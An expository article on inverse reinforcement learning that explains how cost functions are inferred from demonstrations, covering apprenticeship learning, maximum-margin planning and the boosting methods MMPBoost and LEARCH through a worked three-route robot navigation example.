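# Learning reward functions with boosting and deep networks: how expressive cost models are inferred from demonstrations

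## Inferring a cost function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring an objective that would explain recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for how good each state or action is, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, a person drives a car or steers a robot across a field, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which that behaviour would be a good choice. The recorded sequence of states and actions is called a demonstration.

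The name "inverse reinforcement learning" goes back to Stuart Russell. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes his 1998 definition, in which the learner must determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment. Control engineers had an older version of the problem, called inverse optimal control, which Rudolf Kalman solved in 1964 for a simple class of linear systems.

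Inferring rewards from behaviour is of practical interest largely because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. To write a reward function for this, someone has to specify exactly how much each of these matters relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but do not believe they could specify these weights with confidence. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.

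### Decision processes, planners and a three-route example

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of reaching each next state after an action, and a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Many MDPs also include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An IRL problem is an MDP with demonstrations in place of the reward.

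A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. A planner is an algorithm that takes a complete MDP, including its reward, and returns the best policy or path. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes value iteration, a standard planner that gives every state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, until the values settle. When actions have certain outcomes, the MDP is a graph, and a shortest-path algorithm such as Dijkstra's or A* can find the best path. Roboticists working with maps usually speak of cost, which is negative reward, so the planner finds the path with the lowest total cost.

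In an example small enough to work by hand, a robot has to reach a goal by one of three routes: along a road, through trees or over rocks. Its only information about each cell of ground is the cell's brightness in an overhead image.

| Route | Cells | Brightness of each cell | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Trees | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rocks | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The demonstrator takes the road, although it is the longest of the three. Real projects can use similar data. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell trained an outdoor navigation system on paths that a human expert drew between pairs of points on satellite images.

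Brightness is a feature, a measured property of a state or action that the learner uses to compute its cost. Real systems use many features, such as slope, vegetation, colour and height, and a cost function maps them all to one number. A visitation count is the expected number of times a policy visits a state, discounted if the problem has a discount. The demonstrator's counts are 1 for each road cell and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying each cell's count by its brightness and adding the results gives the feature total in the last column, which is 2.5 for the road. With several features, each has its own total.

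### Copying actions and inferring costs

A learner could copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring the objective. This approach, called behavioural cloning, fits a function that predicts the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. It can work well. ALVINN, a driving system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, used a neural network with 30 by 32 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs to map camera images directly to driving actions. Osa and colleagues count it among the early successes of imitation learning because it drove itself across the North American continent.

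Ratliff and colleagues call such systems myopic, because the features of the current state have to capture everything relevant to the current choice, including whatever will matter two hundred metres ahead. Engineers then end up building long-term consequences into the features by hand, which is much of the work that learning should have saved them. Training also doesn't connect one decision to the next, so a classifier can agree with the demonstrator at almost every step and still produce steps that don't lead to the goal.

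Small errors also compound. A cloned policy drifts slightly off the demonstrated course, reaches states the demonstrator never visited, does worse there and drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of states the learner encounters in use differs from the one in training. One remedy is the DAGGER algorithm, in which the learner acts, an expert labels the states it reached with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on the enlarged set, but this requires the expert to stay available.

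In IRL, the learner instead infers a cost for each kind of ground, and a planner that can already search over long distances uses these costs to choose a path. Suppose the robot in the example has inferred a cost of 1 for a cell of brightness 0.5 and 2 for a cell of brightness 0.1 or 0.9. The road then has a total cost of 5 and each alternative has a total cost of 8, so the planner reproduces the demonstration. Suppose the robot then gets a new map where the road makes a detour and takes 9 cells, while the other routes are unchanged. A policy that learned "at the fork, follow the road" would still follow the road, but the planner would take one of the other routes because its total cost is 8 and the road's is now 9.

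Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and at most needs extending to the new states. Osa and colleagues give the example of footstep planning for a four-legged robot, where a function that scores how stable a foothold is carries over to new terrain, unlike a record of where the feet went.

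They don't recommend IRL everywhere, though. They favour learning whichever describes the behaviour more compactly, the reward or the policy. In tying a surgical knot, the shape of the whole movement matters, and a robot can learn the distribution of demonstrated movements directly. One such system needed between 9 and 20 demonstrations per task. For many manipulation tasks, it is also hard to say which features of the scene a reward should depend on. Route-finding over open country is nearly the opposite case, because the choices depend on what lies far ahead and a few local properties of the ground explain many different paths.

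### The first formulations

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first general treatment of the problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy. One of these stores a separate reward for each state in a table, and the other handles infinitely many states by expressing the reward as a weighted sum of given functions. The third algorithm covers the realistic case, in which the learner has only a finite set of observed trajectories.

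Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes all policies equally good, so it explains any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Every method therefore needs a further principle for choosing a reward, such as requiring the demonstrated behaviour to beat alternatives by a margin, or assigning a probability to each path.

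Ng and Russell's heuristic was to prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. This turns the search into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

Four years later Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is the right one. They assumed that the true reward is linear in known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w an unknown list of weights. The expected total reward of a policy π is then

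V(π) = w · μ(π),

where μ(π) is the list of expected discounted feature totals. The weights come out of the sum, so a policy affects its reward only through μ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and w has length at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ε

for every such w, including the true one. Matching the feature totals is enough to match the reward, and the learner never has to know the weights.

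Their algorithm searches in rounds for a policy whose totals match the expert's. It starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest gap. If that gap is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise a planner computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. At the end, the algorithm can combine the listed policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's.

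Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and they gave an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. For 64 features, a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of one per cent of the largest possible total reward, the bound is about ten million trajectories at 95 per cent confidence. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator with five possible actions, a single demonstration of 1,200 samples was enough to estimate an expert's feature totals, and the method imitated several distinct driving styles. They also tested it on 128 by 128 grids, where two variants of the algorithm approached the expert's totals at similar speeds. The hidden reward in those grids was linear in the features by construction, so the experiment tested the algorithm but not the assumption that rewards are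 linear.

The three-route example shows what that assumption can hide. Suppose the algorithm starts with the trees, whose total brightness is 0.4 against the demonstrator's 2.5. The weights that favour the demonstrator reward brightness, so the planner chooses the rocks, at 3.6. In the next round, no weight on brightness puts 2.5 ahead of both 0.4 and 3.6, so the best achievable gap is zero (at a weight of zero) and the algorithm stops. It then blends the two policies, choosing the rocks with probability 21/32 and the trees with probability 11/32, which gives an average brightness of exactly 2.5. The robot never takes the road, yet it does as well as the demonstrator under any reward linear in brightness, as the theorem guarantees.

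Ratliff and colleagues raise a general form of this objection, that infinitely many randomised policies can share the same feature totals yet behave very differently. They add that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that reaches the demonstrated totals, because the human experts are not acting in the robot's simplified MDP and are rarely optimal. If the reward is nonlinear, equal feature totals also no longer imply equal reward.

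The example needs a nonlinear cost that dips at middle brightness. For the road to be the lowest-cost route, a cell of brightness 0.5 must cost less than four-fifths as much as a dark cell and less than four-fifths as much as a bright one. If all costs are positive, a linear function can't satisfy both conditions, even with a constant added per cell, because the middle cell then costs the average of the other two, and five such cells cost more than the lower-cost of the four-cell routes. An engineer could fix this by hand with a feature such as "distance from brightness 0.5", but would need to know beforehand where the cost should dip. An expressive reward model, a family of functions flexible enough to represent such shapes, can find the dip from data.

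### Reproducing behaviour and recovering an objective

Ng and Russell originally had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill through demonstrations, and finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Teaching succeeds if the machine behaves well, but explaining a natural system also requires the inferred function to be close enough to the demonstrator's own for the purpose at hand.

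Researchers often say whether they aim to recover the demonstrator's reward or to imitate its behaviour. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward and that their guarantee does not depend on recovering it. Ratliff and colleagues take no position on whether the demonstrator is minimising any cost at all, and use the cost function to make a planner imitate the demonstrator.

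The second aim matters outside psychology too, because the argument from transfer depends on it. The costs used above were 1 for a road cell and 2 for any other. Costs of 1 and 4 fit the demonstration equally well, since a robot using either set takes the road on the original map, where the road costs 5 and the other route costs 8 or 16. On the map where the road takes 9 cells, a robot using the first set leaves the road (8 against 9), while one using the second stays on it (9 against 16). Which robot does what the demonstrator would have wanted depends on how much the demonstrator minded trees and rocks, and even a perfect copy of the original behaviour doesn't reveal that.

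The two aims also call for different measurements. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the learned reward values with the true ones is a poor test of behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, while a small difference in a few states can lead to a quite different policy. Counting how often the learned and true policies pick the same action can also mislead, since one wrong action in a crucial state may ruin the task. They favour measuring how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward, which they call inverse learning error. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a simulation where researchers set the reward themselves, but not with a human demonstrator.

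## Maximum-margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) judge a cost function by how far the planner's path departs from the demonstrated one, which a roboticist can observe even when the expert is human. Their method, MMP, searches for a cost function under which an ordinary planner returns the expert's path. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, it learns a single set of weights from demonstrations on many maps, each with its own start and goal. The aim is to plan well on maps that have no demonstrations.

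### A margin that grows with the loss

The method first needs a loss, a number that measures how bad it would be to take another path instead of the demonstrated one. The simplest loss adds 1 for each cell on the path that the demonstrator did not visit. In the three-route example, the road has a loss of 0, and the trees and the rocks have a loss of 4 each. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results with a smoothed version, in which nearby paths count as almost correct. Other losses also work, as long as they are sums of non-negative terms for individual states and actions.

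Write C(P) for the cost of a path P, L(P) for its loss, and D for the demonstrated path. MMP asks that

C(D) ≤ C(P) − L(P) for every path P.

The demonstrated path D must have a lower cost than each alternative, by at least that alternative's loss. A path that strays from D by one cell may have only a slightly higher cost, while a path through different terrain must have a much higher one. A planner would choose D if its cost were lower by any amount, but a tiny difference could vanish on the next map, where the features are slightly different.

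### One planning problem for all the constraints

There is one constraint per path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map. On a grid where every path takes 20 steps right and 20 steps down, there are already about 138 billion. But if the inequality holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all the others, so the whole list reduces to

C(D) ≤ min over P of [C(P) − L(P)].

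This reduction comes from earlier work by Taskar and colleagues on structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts whole objects with interdependent parts, such as the labelling of a sentence or a path across a map.

Because the loss is a sum of charges on cells, C(P) − L(P) is the sum, over the cells in P, of each cell's cost minus its charge. Finding the minimum is therefore a normal path-planning problem on a map with modified costs, and A* or Dijkstra's algorithm can solve it unchanged. Modifying the costs in this way is called loss augmentation.

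Loss augmentation lowers the cost of undemonstrated ground during training. In the example, a road cell costs 1 and any other cell costs 2, so on the real map the road costs 5 and the other routes cost 8. On the augmented map each tree or rock cell costs 2 − 1 = 1, so the routes through them cost 4 and the planner chooses one of them over the road. The learner therefore keeps adjusting the costs, even though they already reproduce the demonstration on the real map. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe this as a handicap that makes the learner try harder in training so that it does better afterwards.

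### The norm penalty

The constraints so far are too easy to satisfy, because scaling up all the costs can satisfy them without changing the robot's behavior on any map. With costs of 1 and 2, the road is cheaper by 3, but the required margin is 4. Doubling both costs gives totals of 10 and 16, and the gap of 6 satisfies the constraint. Even a very weak preference can satisfy it this way. Costs of 1 and 1.26 make the road cheaper by only 0.04, but multiplying them by 100 raises the gap to the required 4.

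MMP assumes a linear cost, C(P) = w · f(P), where f(P) is the list of feature totals along the path. To make the margin meaningful, MMP looks for the smallest weights that achieve it by penalising the squared length of w. The learner then has to find weights that separate the paths well for their size. The margin also excludes the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, because zero weights would require 0 ≤ −L(P), which is false for any path with a positive loss.

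In *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) propose another way to choose among the costs that fit. From the set of all weight vectors consistent with an expert's decisions, they choose the one that makes the largest angle with the set's boundary, so that noise in the data is less likely to push it outside the set. For inconsistent data, they relax this into a loss function that, in special cases, equals MMP's structured-margin objective.

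One drawback is that the length of w depends on the units of the features. If one feature has ten times the range of another, a weight on it changes the cost as much as a weight ten times larger on the other, so the penalty favours it for no good reason. Rescaling the features beforehand therefore changes what the method learns.

### Slack and the objective

Demonstrators make mistakes and the features leave things out, so there may be no weights that meet every constraint. MMP therefore gives each demonstration i a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may miss its margin, and charges for it:

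minimise (1/N) Σ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to Cᵢ(Dᵢ) ≤ min over P of [Cᵢ(P) − Lᵢ(P)] + ζᵢ.

N is the number of demonstrations, and λ balances small weights against small violations. Gammelli and colleagues cite slack as an advantage over Abbeel and Ng's formulation, which can return a weight of zero when the expert is imperfect, as it did in the three-route example.

Since slack is costly, the solution uses no more of it than it needs, and each ζᵢ equals the amount by which its constraint fails. Substituting that amount removes the constraints and leaves a single function to minimise:

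R(w) = (1/N) Σ { Cᵢ(Dᵢ) − min over P of [Cᵢ(P) − Lᵢ(P)] } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The term in braces is never negative, because the demonstrated path is itself one of the candidates and has no loss. The function is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. It is convex because each C(P) − L(P) is linear in w, the minimum of linear functions is concave, and subtracting a concave function gives a convex one. With only two candidate paths, the problem becomes a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes.

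### Learning by planning repeatedly

The original paper gives two ways to minimise R. The first includes the planning problem in the optimisation by adding a variable for the value of each state. This produces a quadratic program in which the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations. General-purpose software can solve the program for small problems, but the program for a large map may be too big even to write down.

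The second is the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to convex functions with kinks. R has a kink wherever two paths tie for the minimum. At such a point the slope of either path will do as the direction of the next step. Let n(P) be the list of visitation counts of path P and F the table that holds the features of every state-action pair, so that f(P) = F n(P). If Pᵢ* is the planner's path on the augmented version of map i, a subgradient is

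g = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ [n(Dᵢ) − n(Pᵢ*)] + λw.

The bracketed term is the difference in visitation counts between the demonstrator and the planner, and F converts it into a difference in feature totals. The learner then replaces w by w − αg for a small step size α, plans again and repeats. Each update lowers the cost of features that are more common along the demonstrated path and raises the cost of those more common along the planner's path. If the two feature totals are equal, only the norm penalty changes the weights.

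Suppose that in the three-route example a cell of brightness x costs a + bx, so the features are a constant 1 and the brightness. Start with a = 2 and b = 0, use a step size of 0.1 and ignore the norm penalty. On the augmented map the road costs 10 and the other two routes cost 4 each. Suppose the planner breaks the tie by picking the trees. The road has one more cell than the trees and 2.1 more total brightness, so the subgradient is (1, 2.1), and the weights become a = 1.9 and b = −0.21. Bright ground now costs less than dark ground, and the planner picks the rocks. The rocks also have one fewer cell than the road, but their total brightness is 1.1 higher, so the next update gives a = 1.8 and b = −0.10. With further updates, b hovers around zero while a falls by 0.1 at every step.

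### Positive costs

The update allows a to fall below zero. With a = −4 and b = 0, the road has a cost of −20 and the other routes have a cost of −16, or −20 after loss augmentation, so every margin constraint holds. The road has the lowest cost before augmentation because it is the longest route and each cell lowers the total by 4. On a real grid, a robot with these costs would drive in circles forever, since each lap would lower its total cost.

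Planners such as A* require costs above zero. A* decides where to search next by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never exceed the true remaining cost. Ratliff and colleagues require strictly positive costs so that such an estimate exists. After each update, they project the weights back to values that satisfy this limit, for instance by repeatedly correcting the cell that violates it most. Subtracting the loss can also make a cell's cost negative even when its learned cost is positive. Setting the minimum cost above the largest loss for any cell prevents this.

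### Why no linear cost explains the three-route demonstration

No linear cost that stays positive can give the road the lowest cost. Let m = a + 0.5b be the cost of a cell of brightness 0.5. The road costs 5m, while the trees (4a + 0.4b) and the rocks (4a + 3.6b) average 4m, so for positive m at least one of them has a lower cost than the road, however many demonstrations choose the road.

The objective shows what the learner does instead. The cheaper of the two alternatives costs 4m − 1.6|b|, so, leaving out the norm penalty,

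R = 5m − (4m − 1.6|b| − 4) = m + 1.6|b| + 4.

This is smallest when b = 0 and m is at the lowest permitted cost. All cells then cost the same, and the robot takes one of the two shorter routes. Slack lets the optimisation finish, but the resulting costs contain no information about the ground.

The same thing happened on real images. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues gave linear MMP only smoothed versions of a greyscale satellite image as features. The best linear cost it found varied very little across the map, so the planner took short paths regardless of the expert's behaviour.

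Better features can remove the obstacle. If dark, middling and bright cells each have a separate weight, the cost is still linear in the features, and costs of 4/3 per road cell and 8/3 per other cell meet the margin exactly. The road path then costs 20/3, and subtracting the margin of 4 from the other paths' cost of 32/3 also gives 20/3. Boosting, the subject of the next section, finds such divisions of the brightness scale during training, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

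### Early tests

In the first satellite experiment, Ratliff and colleagues used features of this more helpful kind. They sorted the colours of an overhead image into five classes and added smoothed versions of each. They trained the system on a single path in one part of the image and had A* plan in another part. The planner followed roads when trained on a path along a road, and kept under the trees when trained on a path that did so. The same map and features gave two quite different cost functions, although the evidence is one example of each, judged by eye.

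A second experiment used laser and colour measurements from a helicopter to compare MMP with two alternatives. One, a classifier that predicted the next move, was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the expert's poorly even though its features included the distance and direction of the goal. The other learned costs directly from regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew the planner well, adjusted the labels over several rounds and had already seen MMP's cost maps. The resulting maps looked right, but A* planned significantly worse on them than on the MMP maps, evidently because a planner adds up the costs of hundreds of cells and small errors in their relative costs can change the route.

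### Guarantees

R is an upper bound on the loss of the path the robot will actually take. Let Q be the cheapest path on the real map, without augmentation. Since C(Q) ≤ C(D),

L(Q) ≤ C(D) − [C(Q) − L(Q)] ≤ C(D) − min over P of [C(P) − L(P)],

which is the term in braces in R. Driving that term to zero forces the loss to zero. In the three-route example the term can't fall to 4, and the robot's loss is exactly 4.

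With a constant step size, the method approaches the minimum quickly but only reaches a region around it. With steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t it converges to the minimum itself, more slowly. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, also analyse a learner that meets one problem after another, plans a path, then sees the correct one and updates. If the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the step sizes are suitable, the total loss after T problems is at most

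Σ rₜ(w*) + ‖w*‖ √(T(1 + ln T)),

where w* is any fixed set of weights and rₜ(w*) is its braced term on problem t. For ‖w*‖ = 1, the second part comes to about 0.24 per problem after 100 problems and 0.03 after 10,000. A related result bounds the expected loss on new problems drawn from the same source, and neither bound grows with the size of the map.

Both results compare the learner with the best linear cost, which may itself be poor. A robot shown the three-route map ten thousand times could take the tree route every time without violating the bound, because the term in braces is above 4 for every permitted w*.

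The theory is also weaker if the planner is approximate. Ratliff and colleagues show that a planner with a known approximation ratio gives a kind of approximate subgradient, and that learning with approximate subgradients loses only a constant factor. But the two results use different notions of approximation, so they don't combine into a guarantee for approximate planning.

A more basic limitation, which also affects flexible cost functions, is that the learned costs may not favour the most popular route. Suppose 40 per cent of people making a trip take the road and 30 per cent take each of two other routes, and let every wrong route have a loss of 1. If the road's cost is lower than the others' by d, between 0 and 1, each road demonstration contributes 1 − d to the objective and any other contributes 1 + d. The average is 0.4(1 − d) + 0.6(1 + d) = 1 + 0.2d, which is lowest at d = 0, so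 the best costs are equal for all three routes. If 60 per cent took the road, the average would be 1 − 0.2d, and the best costs would favour the road by the full margin, d = 1.

*A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014) states that, in ordinary classification, this kind of margin loss can fail whenever every option has a probability below one half. According to *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models* (2018), structured prediction has the same problem except in limited special cases, and neither unlimited data nor expressive features fix it.

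In road traffic, many routes may each have a modest share of trips. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tested linear MMP on recorded trips in a set of metropolitan areas. MMP reproduced 42.4 per cent of driving routes exactly, about the same as a hand-designed cost based on travel time and penalties (42.7 per cent). A linear version of the maximum-entropy method, which assigns every path a probability, reached 45.2 per cent. For two-wheelers, MMP did better than the hand-designed cost, at 46.9 per cent against 44.8. According to the paper, MMP is easier to scale because its inner loop needs only a fast planner, but it lacks robustness to real-world noise. Osa and colleagues list maximum entropy as the dominant choice in more recent work.

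None of the guarantees concerns the demonstrator's own costs, because the objective only measures imitation. The example shows how much the learned costs depend on the method's settings. Suppose each kind of ground has its own weight, the minimum cost is 1, and λ is small enough for the learner to meet the margins in full. If the loss charges 0.5 for each undemonstrated cell, the smallest weights are 1 for the road and 1.75 for trees and rocks. If it charges 2, they are 1 and 3.25. Both sets of weights reproduce the demonstration. On the later map, the road takes 9 cells and so costs 9, while leaving it costs 7 with the first set and 13 with the second. The first robot therefore leaves the road and the second stays on it, only because the engineer chose a different loss before training.

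## Boosting nonlinear cost functions

Boosting can learn the divisions of the brightness scale that linear MMP must be given in the three-route example. It is a general machine-learning technique that builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, such as small decision trees. Each new function corrects errors that remain in the sum so far.

Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, combined boosting with maximum-margin planning (MMP) in an algorithm called MMPBoost. In *Learning to Search* (2009), Ratliff and colleagues presented a simpler algorithm, LEARCH, which they came to prefer. Like linear MMP, both algorithms plan with the current costs and learn from where the plan differs from the demonstration.

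### Gradient descent over functions

In linear MMP, the learner reduces the objective by changing a list of weights. A boosting algorithm changes the cost function itself, which could in principle take any value at any feature vector. Mason et al. and Friedman developed this view of boosting in 1999. Let c(x) be the cost of a cell with features x. The objective R is still the average gap between the cost of the demonstrated path and the lowest path cost on the augmented map, but Ratliff et al. omit the norm penalty because the number of boosting rounds already limits how complex c can become.

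To see which changes in c reduce R, take a single demonstration D and let P* be the planner's path on the augmented map. Raise the cost of cells with one exact feature vector x by a tiny amount ε, and leave all other costs alone. Each visit to such a cell adds ε to the cost of its path, so R changes by

ε × (visits to x on D − visits to x on P*).

Raising the cost of such cells reduces R if the planner visits them more often than the demonstrator does, and lowering it reduces R if the demonstrator visits them more often. If both visit them equally often, including when neither visits them, changing the cost does not affect R.

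The number in brackets, taken at every x, is the functional gradient. It tells the learner how to change a whole function in order to reduce an objective, just as an ordinary gradient does for a list of parameters. Here it is a set of spikes, one at each feature vector that either path visits, and zero everywhere else. In formal terms each spike is a Dirac delta function δₓ, which is zero except at x and has a total area of 1. Since c(x) = ∫ δₓ(z) c(z) dz, the value of c at x is linear in c and has the gradient δₓ. The full gradient is therefore

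∇R = (1/N) Σ { sum of δₓ over the cells of Dᵢ − sum of δₓ over the cells of Pᵢ* }.

Linear MMP starts from the same visits but multiplies them by the features, so it reacts only to differences in feature totals. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes the nonlinear method as reducing errors in visitation counts instead. In the three-route example, Abbeel and Ng's random blend of trees and rocks has exactly the same total brightness as the road, so the feature totals contain no error. The visitation counts contain a large error, because the blend never visits a cell of brightness 0.5.

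The learner can't change the cost only at the spikes, because it would then change the cost at brightness 0.50 but not at 0.51, and would learn nothing about a new map. Silver and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

Boosting instead looks for a simple function h that resembles the spikes but has a value everywhere. It gives each cell on the planner's path the label +1, meaning that its cost should rise, and each cell on the demonstrated path the label −1. From a limited set of functions, such as trees with a few leaves, it then picks the h with the largest value of

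Σ αⱼ yⱼ h(xⱼ),

where yⱼ is the label of feature vector xⱼ and αⱼ is the number of visits. If h can only be +1 or −1, every correct label adds its weight to this sum and every mistake subtracts it, so the best h is the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes. Any standard classification program can search for it. The learner adds a small multiple of h to the cost function, plans again and fits the next h.

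A regression program can do the same job. It minimises Σ αⱼ (yⱼ − h(xⱼ))², which amounts to maximising

Σ αⱼ yⱼ h(xⱼ) − ½ Σ αⱼ h(xⱼ)².

When h is always +1 or −1, the second term is constant and the two criteria are equivalent. For other functions, the second term penalises large values of h rather than large weights, so the units of the features don't affect the result as they do in linear MMP.

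### MMPBoost

MMPBoost keeps linear MMP and turns each classifier into a new feature. It repeats five steps:

1. Fit the linear weights to the current features and compute the loss-augmented cost map.
2. Plan the best path on that map.
3. Label the feature vectors on the planner's path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier on these labels.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map and add its output as a new feature.

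One round is enough for the three-route example. Linear MMP makes all cells equally costly, and suppose the planner breaks the tie by taking the trees. The classifier then has to separate four cells of brightness 0.1, labelled +1, from five cells of brightness 0.5, labelled −1. A tree with one split can do this at the midpoint, 0.3. Let h(x) be 1 below the split and −1 above it. The linear model now has a constant, the brightness x and h to work with, and the cost

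c(x) = 1 + (10/3)x + (4/3)h(x)

comes to 8/3 for a tree cell, 4/3 for a road cell and 8/3 for a rock cell. These are the costs that met the margin exactly when each kind of ground had its own weight. The split puts road and rocks in the same class, but the weight on brightness separates them again.

Refitting the weights also keeps the costs positive. Ratliff and colleagues say that linear MMP's projection step is harder to apply to a general function, and MMPBoost avoids this by running linear MMP inside every round. However, the resulting program is more complicated and tends to converge more slowly than LEARCH. Kernel methods, another standard way to make linear models nonlinear, would also work with MMP, but Bagnell and colleagues say they can need a lot of memory and computation.

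Bagnell and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on overhead images. A teacher drew paths between pairs of points, and the learner received only the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear MMP again planned nearly straight lines with these features, but MMPBoost, using regression trees with ten leaves, followed the teacher's routes much better on a held-out region. Its first new feature was largely a road detector, although roads were not labelled in the input. MMPBoost also did better than a version of linear MMP that was given extra features engineers had designed for this imagery. But the held-out region resembled the training region, so the test provides little evidence of how well MMPBoost would work on unfamiliar landscapes.

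A second experiment concerned obstacle avoidance. An experienced operator drove a large robot by remote control through several kilometres of difficult terrain while its laser scanners and cameras recorded the surroundings. Bagnell and colleagues extracted 301 examples from the recordings. Each paired a map of the area within 10 metres of the robot with the path it took to the edge of that area. The features included the slope of the ground and the density of laser returns at various heights. Since the operator's intentions were unknown, the researchers assumed that the next 10 metres of driving matched the path the operator had in mind. The planner added the estimated cost from each point on the edge of the local map to the final goal, to account for what lay beyond the map.

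The robot already had a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. MMPBoost started from that system's features and added decision trees with eight leaves. After a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than the engineered system's. In one case, the engineered system planned a route through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the route on the narrow path the operator had taken. But this average was computed on the same 301 examples used for training, with no separate test set. The lower loss shows that MMPBoost can fit human driving more closely than hand-tuning did, but not how well the learned costs work on new terrain.

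In a third application, the demonstrator was a computer program that plans a legged robot's individual footsteps. It finds good routes but takes a lot of computation, so Bagnell and colleagues used its body paths to teach a faster planner that treats the robot as a single moving object. The fast planner's cost estimates then guide the slow planner's search. On held-out terrain, the learned costs were low in the middle of flat platforms and higher near their edges, where a foot might slip off.

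A later paper, *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classifiers are trained only on the demonstrated path and the planner's current path, so they can't account for a new feature's effect on the rest of the map. In the three-route example, the first tree gives the rocks the same label as the road, although its training data included no rock cells. MMPBoost corrected this by refitting the weight on brightness, but LEARCH needs another round of planning to correct it.

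### Adding to the logarithm of the cost

LEARCH also fits a function h to the +1 and −1 labels, but it adds h to the logarithm of the cost. Let s be the log-cost, so that c = exp(s). It starts at 0 everywhere, which makes every cell cost 1. In each round the planner works on a map with costs exp(s) minus the loss, the learner collects labels from all the demonstrations and fits h, and then it updates

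s ← s + αh, which is the same as c ← c × exp(αh).

A positive h therefore multiplies the cost by a factor above 1, and a negative h by a factor below 1. LEARCH never refits its earlier steps.

In the three-route example, let the loss again be 1 per cell off the road, the step size α be 0.5, and h be a decision tree with one split and outputs +1 and −1. The road initially has a cost of 5, and each alternative has a cost of 4. Subtracting the losses leaves 5 for the road and 0 for each alternative, and the planner breaks the tie between the alternatives by choosing the route through the trees. The labels are the same as in the MMPBoost example, so h splits at 0.3 again. The log-cost rises to 0.5 below the split and falls to −0.5 above it.

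The first round lowered the cost of the rock cells along with that of the road cells. The route through the rocks has only four cells, so the planner takes it in the second round. The learner labels the rock cells +1 and the road cells −1, and the new decision tree splits at 0.7. Cells darker than 0.7 get a lower cost and brighter cells a higher one. This reverses the first round's increase for the trees and its decrease for the rocks.

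| Stage | Log-cost per cell (trees, road, rocks) | Route cost (trees, road, rocks) | Route cost minus loss (trees, road, rocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 5, 4 | 0, 5, 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 6.59, 3.03, 2.43 | 2.59, 3.03, −1.57 |
| After round 2 | 0, −1, 0 | 4, 1.84, 4 | 0, 1.84, 0 |

After two rounds, a road cell costs exp(−1), or about 0.37, and any other cell costs 1. The road's total cost is 1.84, compared with 4 for each alternative, so the robot reproduces the demonstration. The sum of the two trees has a dip at middle brightness that neither tree has alone.

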